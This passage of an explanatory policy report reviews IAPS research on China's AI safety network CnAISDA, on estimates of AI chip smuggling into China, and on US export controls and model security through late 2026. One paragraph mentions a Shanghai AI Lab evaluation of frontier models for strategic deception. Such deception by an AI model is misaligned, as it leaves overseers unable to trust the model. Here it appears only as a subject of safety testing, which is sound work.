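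One contender was Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. IAPS researchers doubted the network's importance because it had weak links to the government and an English-only website. In a September talk at the United Nations, Zeng showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. CnAISDA made its public debut at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

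The founders built CnAISDA as a coalition of eight existing institutions, much as Canada, France and India had done with their own institutes, so the government did not have to choose between competing groups. Tsinghua University supplies its address and telephone number. In mid-2025 CnAISDA seemed to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, while the British AISI had started with £50 million a year and by then had more than 100 staff.

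Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in international discussions of AI, including with other AISIs. It does not test models, although some of its members do. DigiChina, a Stanford project that studied the network just before its launch, also found a consortium with no clear status as a government office. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who became its main public advocate, said it had government support. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, later confirmed this.

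### Who joined and who did not

Four of the five institutions that IAPS had recommended are in the network: CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab, BAAI and the Institute for AI International Governance, which takes part through Tsinghua. The fifth, TC260, is not. The network's other members are Peking University, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (where Zeng works) and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). The network does not include the new municipal institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, which IAPS thought might be hoping for official recognition.

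In August 2025 IAPS added a note to the 2024 report saying that it described most of CnAISDA's members. This somewhat overstates the report's coverage, since it has full entries on only four of the eight, counting Tsinghua. Still, IAPS had identified the core of the network from open sources months before the network was formed.

CCID was the unexpected member, as it had played little part in international discussions of AI. It belongs to the same ministry as CAICT, coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and does some work for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID may provide administrative support, as it does for industry bodies, or that it may be there to represent industrial development alongside members who care more about safety. They have no direct evidence for either explanation.

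In March 2025, a month after the Paris launch, BIS put BAAI on the Entity List, which made it a difficult partner for Americans. In AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a follow-up to the Carnegie paper, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) explain that the listing does not forbid non-commercial contact. But they expected it to discourage even permitted exchanges, because conversation is hard to distinguish from technology transfer on a subject as technical as AI.

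Washington usually justifies such listings by citing an organisation's ties to a foreign military. Elmgren and Guest had ruled out Peng Cheng Lab for that reason but raised no similar concern about BAAI. They had said that their recommendations were not blanket approval, and BAAI remained useful to other countries, including Singapore, which had worked with it to probe AI systems for weaknesses. But the 2024 report did not warn American readers that a recommended partner might be sanctioned. It also mentioned in a footnote that Shanghai AI Lab shared some staff with SenseTime, a company already under American sanctions, but did not assess the extent of the overlap.

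### Real concern or a seat at the table

The best evidence that CnAISDA reflects real concern is that two of the people behind it warned about AI's dangers before they had an institute to promote. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "we are going to be eliminated" if nobody acts. Xue Lan, who heads the Institute for AI International Governance and advises China's State Council, co-wrote an article in *Science* warning of an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

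CnAISDA's founding text is also more direct about catastrophic risk than those of some Western counterparts. It calls for scientists and governments to agree on limits that would give early warning when a system could cause a catastrophe or threaten human survival. When France and India announced their institutes a few weeks earlier, neither discussed losing control of advanced AI. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues suggest that the CnAISDA group may be influencing China's leaders, but the evidence is mostly the timing.

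Other evidence suggests that Beijing backed CnAISDA to take part in global discussions, which Singer and colleagues conclude was probably its main motive. CnAISDA launched abroad, had a website only in English and placed no new duties on Chinese developers. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first.

Both readings can be true, since the founders can be sincerely worried while the government values them for the access they bring. Whether the founders can change how Chinese companies behave matters more. Singer and colleagues proposed the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 as an early test, where they would look for concrete commitments.

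### What Chinese companies promised

Chinese companies had already made two sets of promises. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, developers from several countries agreed to publish safety frameworks, which set the level of risk that would trigger extra precautions. The Chinese developer Zhipu signed at the time, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed at the Paris summit. In December 2024 China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which CAICT leads, issued a domestic version that closely resembled the Seoul text. Seventeen companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

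The commitments reappeared under CnAISDA's name at the Shanghai conference, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek did not sign this time. According to the AI Frontiers article, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025, though compliance was patchy in other countries too. The article does not cover whether the seventeen domestic signatories kept their promises. The second signing is a weak result on the test that Singer and colleagues had set, because DeepSeek was absent and there was no evidence that anyone had complied after the first signing.

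At the time of the conference, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing risks from frontier AI and an analysis of the risks posed by Chinese and foreign models. The work covered strategic deception and AI that conducts research by itself, which Chinese researchers had previously studied little. The lab used Inspect, the British AISI's testing software. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, saw the results as a sign that Chinese testing was converging with British and American practice. The work also supports IAPS's choice of the lab as a partner for technical research. But companies don't have to follow the framework just because a state-backed lab published it.

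### CnAISDA by late 2026

CnAISDA was still active in 2026, mainly organising meetings. On 18 July, at that year's World AI Conference, it held a closed-door meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports more than 70 participants, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. Yao presented a Tsinghua team's work on safety benchmarks and automated testing, and a researcher from Shanghai AI Lab described a model for grading how mature an organisation's safety work is.

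The institute's account lists the same eight founding members, including BAAI. According to the account, CnAISDA will continue to "advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation" and promote standards, a broader role than Singer and colleagues found in 2025. But the technical work presented at the meeting still came from member institutions, and there is no public sign that CnAISDA has begun testing models itself.

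Two days before the meeting, China also opened a separate channel for AI diplomacy by founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 member countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). Xi promised 5,000 AI training places over five years, mainly as development assistance. CnAISDA is still the body for technical exchanges with foreign AISIs, but it is no longer the main symbol of China's ambitions in AI governance.

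The Chinese government is still working on the supervision system that the party called for in 2024. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported the same month that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. If the security ministry takes the lead on the new system, the scientists whom foreign AISIs meet through CnAISDA may have little say in how it works.

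## Keeping restricted AI chips and models out of China

IAPS's compute team studied how Chinese buyers obtained AI chips that the United States had forbidden them to buy. In 2023 the team thought smuggling was small in scale but could grow. By 2025 one of the same researchers thought it had probably passed 100,000 chips a year.

### Two routes into China

Grunewald and Aird defined smuggling as physically moving a restricted chip into China. Their definition didn't cover a Chinese company putting chips in an Indonesian data centre and using them from China, which US law allowed. They called smuggling large-scale if it exceeded 25,000 top Nvidia chips a year, roughly the number that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4.

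The report's guess was that hundreds of restricted chips were smuggled into China in 2023, with a 95% interval of 25 to 5,000. The evidence was slight. Reuters had found vendors who could supply A100s in small numbers, and a video on Chinese social media showed four H100s. Few Chinese companies needed to smuggle chips because they could still legally buy the A800 and H800, which performed nearly as well. BIS removed that option soon after the report came out by banning both chips.

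The report's main forecast was for 2025, and it rested on two possible routes.

On the first route, smugglers set up shell companies in several Asian and Middle Eastern countries. Each poses as a start-up or trading firm and buys about 100 chips a year from a local distributor. The smugglers then relabel the chips and fly them to China. Grunewald and Aird counted 21 Nvidia distributors in the countries smugglers were likely to use and expected the number to grow 1.7 times by 2025. They assumed that 60% would sell to smugglers at any given time, each to about three shell companies. Their median estimate for this route was 1,500 chips, with an interval of 10 to 190,000. Multiplying their central assumptions gives more than 6,000 chips, so the median can't simply be the product of those assumptions.

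On the second route, smugglers run real cloud companies as fronts. The companies buy chips in bulk from Nvidia or from server makers, rent some to customers and send the rest to China. The chips they keep help them pass an inspection. Grunewald and Aird assumed two such fronts, each buying 8,000 chips a year and diverting 80% of them, which gave a median estimate of 14,000 smuggled chips (900 to 210,000). An export enforcement expert told them such a scheme could run unnoticed for years.

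Smuggling would add about 25% to the price of a chip on the first route and 3% on the second, too little to deter a determined buyer. Grunewald and Aird forecast that 5,500 chips would be smuggled in 2025, with an interval of 150 to 200,000, after considering both routes and allowing for smuggling being harder than it looks from the outside. They put the chance of more than 25,000 at about 20%. The forecast applied only if people linked to the Chinese state tried to smuggle chips on a large scale and the US government took no new countermeasures.

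### Evidence of a larger trade

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, the second of the two CNAS papers, concluded that a concerted effort was under way. They gave four reasons:

- **Precedent.** Chinese sellers shipped over $570 million worth of US chips to Russia in 2022 despite sanctions, up from $51 million the year before.
- **Incentive.** The best banned chip was about seven times as good for training AI as the best chip that China could import legally. Of 22 notable models developed only in China, developers had trained just two on Chinese chips.
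- **Press investigations.** Six news outlets reported large-scale smuggling. In one case a Chinese company ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a Malaysian shell company. Its broker rented data-centre space to hold the chips until Nvidia's inspectors had been and gone.
- **Online listings.** The authors found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese platforms. The stock that the sellers claimed implied a total of around 100,000 H100s.

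The first two reasons show motive and opportunity but include no quantities. The listings do include quantities, but Grunewald and Fist accept that some listings were fake and treat them mainly as evidence that a market exists. The estimate therefore depends mostly on journalists' interviews with people in the trade.

Grunewald and Fist used this material to estimate the number of chips smuggled in 2024. They ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates a result and repeats the process many times to produce a range. They used the two routes from 2023 but estimated the first from the Chinese end, assuming between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month. They gave a 75% chance that smugglers used only the first route, a 20% chance that they also used cloud fronts, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was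 wrong. The median estimate was about 140,000 chips, and the range ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

The result depends most on the assumed number of chips sold per vendor. By the paper's count, press reports suggested an average of about 200 chips per vendor per year. The simulation uses that figure as the bottom of its range because several single deals exceeded 2,000 chips. If 75 vendors had each sold only 200, the total would have been 15,000. The large deals are a fair reason to go higher, but the paper also notes that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders than small ones.

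They then compared smuggled chips with China's other new supplies in 2024, which were Huawei's Ascend chips and about a million H20s that Nvidia sold legally. They estimated that smuggling provided 1% to 40% of the computing power China gained for training models (median 10%), and 1% to 30% for running them (median 6%). The second share is lower because they assumed that the H20 runs finished models much more efficiently than the H100 does.

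### How the estimates compare

A third estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that 660,000 "H100-equivalents" had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks computing power and AI models.

| Estimate | Period | Unit | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird, current level | 2023 | Chips | Hundreds | 25 to 5,000 |
| Grunewald and Aird, conditional forecast | 2025 | Chips | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 |
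| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | Chips | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | Chips | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | Chips | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | H100-equivalents | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Grunewald and Fist's 2025 median of 140,000 chips is about 25 times the median in Grunewald and Aird's 2023 forecast, and near the top of that forecast's interval. The forecast used a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of high values, and under it the chance of 140,000 chips or more is about 4%.

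The two figures also cover different years. In the first CNAS paper, which offers a closer match, Fist and Grunewald gave a 50% chance that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. The later median for that year is 11 times higher. For 2025, the year of the original forecast, Epoch AI's median of 280,000 is above the forecast's interval.

Changed conditions explain some of the gap. Grunewald and Aird wrote while the A800 and H800 were still legal, and they imagined an operation with at least the tacit support of the Chinese state. Journalists instead found a commercial market with dozens of independent sellers. Grunewald and Aird correctly predicted that smuggling would grow as the gap between legal and banned chips widened, but greatly underestimated how fast.

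Epoch AI's headline total covers all years through 2025 and measures computing power rather than the number of chips, so it is not directly comparable with either IAPS figure. An older A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a newer Nvidia Blackwell chip counts as more than one H100. Measured in chips, Epoch AI's figure for 2024 is only about a fifth higher than Grunewald and Fist's.

That agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, partly because Epoch AI took its range for the number of vendors in 2024 from Grunewald and Fist, who also commented on its work. The more independent half of its model starts from chips that prosecutors or reporters say went missing, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of these. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, and Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed,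 a cloud company in Singapore, seemed to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Epoch AI then assumed that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of all diversion, a guess based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the Megaspeed allegation is true, the case closely resembles the cloud fronts that Grunewald and Aird described in 2023.

### How to stop the smuggling

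Grunewald and Aird made six recommendations in 2023. They were highly confident in two: that BIS should keep a registry of exported AI chips, with serial numbers, owners and locations, and that Congress should increase the agency's budget. They thought the other four deserved further study: stricter checks by exporters, licences for exports to key third countries, a joint programme across government agencies to secure the supply chain, and help for Southeast Asian countries in verifying buyers. They estimated that all six together would cut the chance of large-scale smuggling in 2025 from one in five to one in twenty or less.

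The registry would let BIS pick chips at random and ask their owners to produce them. If smugglers had taken 10,000 chips out of a million, each chip picked would have a 1% chance of being missing, so checking 500 would almost certainly reveal the smuggling. Grunewald and Aird estimate that the registry and inspections would cost $10 million to $12 million a year.

| Measure | 2023 report | 2025 paper |
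|---|---|---|
| Tracking sales | Registry at BIS, with random inspections | Notice to BIS when more than 100 chips move or change owner abroad within three months |
| BIS budget | About $50 million more | $313 million in total, up from $191 million |
| Exporters' checks on buyers | Licence conditions, as an idea for study | Stronger voluntary checks, with plans shared with BIS |
| Location verification | Mentioned as a more severe alternative to the registry | Recommended for all controlled chips |
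| Whistleblower rewards | None | A share of the penalty, plus private lawsuits |

The sixth recommendation in 2025 was for intelligence agencies to map smuggling networks and share their findings with BIS. BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and about $55 million a year for enforcement. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers made more than twice that amount from three reported deals.

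Location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server in a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. With servers around Asia, an owner could show that a chip is outside China without revealing its exact address or what it is computing. Grunewald and Fist thought Nvidia could add the feature to existing chips through a firmware update. The method can't recover a chip that has already reached China, but it would show which chips had stopped reporting and who had bought them.

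Exporters have little reason to find out where their chips end up, because they face criminal penalties only for wilful violations. To address this, Grunewald and Fist wanted Congress to reward whistleblowers by copying the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. They also proposed *qui tam* lawsuits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the money. Both would be open to foreigners, since most violations probably happen abroad.

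### From smuggling to competition with China

In 2025 IAPS presented chip enforcement as a way for America to stay ahead of China in AI. Grunewald argued in *AI Chip Smuggling is the Default, not the Exception* that if the United States wants to outcompete China, "it needs to strengthen, not weaken, its AI chip export regime."

In March 2025 IAPS answered a White House request for advice on its AI Action Plan. The *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) made denying adversaries advanced computing one of three goals. It recommended restricting the H20, testing a chip registry, studying the feasibility of location verification and rewarding whistleblowers. It argued that AI companies already spend 60% to 80% of their computing power on serving users, so a chip shortage would force Chinese developers to choose between research and deployment. The Commerce Department restricted the H20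 the next month, though nothing public shows that IAPS's advice played a part. The administration reversed the decision in July. In reactions published by IAPS, its staff called the finished plan, also released in July, "a very promising start".

The diffusion rule used tiers to set other countries' access to American chips. In March IAPS proposed keeping the tiers but telling countries how they could move into the top one, for example by enforcing export controls better. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, BIS began to rescind the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

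IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* argued that a successor to the framework should aim to steer chips towards the United States and its partners, limit imports by any country, including allies, that failed to uphold US controls, and protect important AI models stored abroad.

The third aim matters because a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, gets the model without needing the chips that trained it. IAPS calls this a "compute shortcut". In *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, IAPS argued that the greatest danger lay in models that companies used internally but had not yet released. It returned to the subject in the article *The Hidden AI Frontier*. IAPS wanted the government to write security standards for model weights and give AI developers classified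 briefings on cyber threats. Better chip controls make stealing models more attractive, so chip controls and model security depend on each other.

IAPS has also published a memo on deterrence between states racing to build superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. A state in such a race might hold back for fear that a rival would sabotage its project. This matters for chip policy because a country that cannot get enough chips to keep up may have more reason to attack the leader's data centres.

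### Objections to the controls

Some critics say too many chips get past the controls for them to be worthwhile, and many pointed to DeepSeek as proof that the controls had failed. Grunewald and Fist replied that DeepSeek trained its best-known models on H800s, which it bought before the October 2023 ban and which were only 10% to 30% less powerful than the chips available elsewhere. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem, and that money never had been. This answers the point about DeepSeek well but does not settle the wider objection. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Supporters conclude from such figures that Washington should enforce the rules better, but a critic can reply that BIS has had since 2022 to do so.

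The controls also generally allow Chinese customers to rent restricted chips in data centres outside China, so even perfect enforcement against smuggling would not cut them off. IAPS's March 2025 response asked only that cloud companies report their sales to Chinese customers.

Another objection is that a ban gives Chinese companies a protected market in which to develop their own chips. Grunewald and Aird expected Chinese chips to stay at least a generation behind for the next decade, and few models have been trained on them so far, which supports that view. Huawei also relied heavily on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which reportedly made enough parts for a million Ascend chips despite sanctions. Beijing restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed sales again in 2025, so relaxing the controls may not win the market back once China has decided to build up its own industry.

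The controls may also make cooperation harder. Grunewald and Aird did not expect stricter enforcement to noticeably affect relations with China, because governments regard catching smugglers as "fair game". One of their reviewers, who knew more about China, disagreed with the view that new rules do more damage than enforcement. The listing of BAAI shows that trade restrictions can discourage even permitted contact between scientists. But the two governments agreed to create an AI incident channel in September 2026 while chip controls were in force, so the controls do not rule out cooperation on safety.

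### The rules in late 2026

The licensing policy of January 2026 lets Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, so the rules are looser than IAPS had asked for. By November, Congress was pushing for tighter rules. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*, reported that lawmakers also wanted more oversight of the Commerce Department's handling of export policy. The Senate Banking Committee planned to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the head of BIS in early December, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026).

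Three House committees arranged interviews with Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang and its general counsel, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026). After Huang's interview on 1 December, the committee's chairman accused him of "willful blindness" to national security risks, CBS News reported in *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026).

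The Chip Security Act would turn part of IAPS's programme into law by requiring exporters to verify where their chips are. At the start of December 2026, it was one of three chip-security bills that Congress was considering adding to the annual defence bill, whose final text was due that month.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

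The bill is weaker than what Grunewald and Fist proposed. It would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including inspections and companies' own statements, so it might not lead to location verification at all. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. That version gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with six months in the original bill of May 2025, and calls for "periodic" inspections. Rehman points out that owners who know when inspectors are coming can prepare, as the broker in Malaysia did. Grunewald and Aird had wanted random inspections for this reason.
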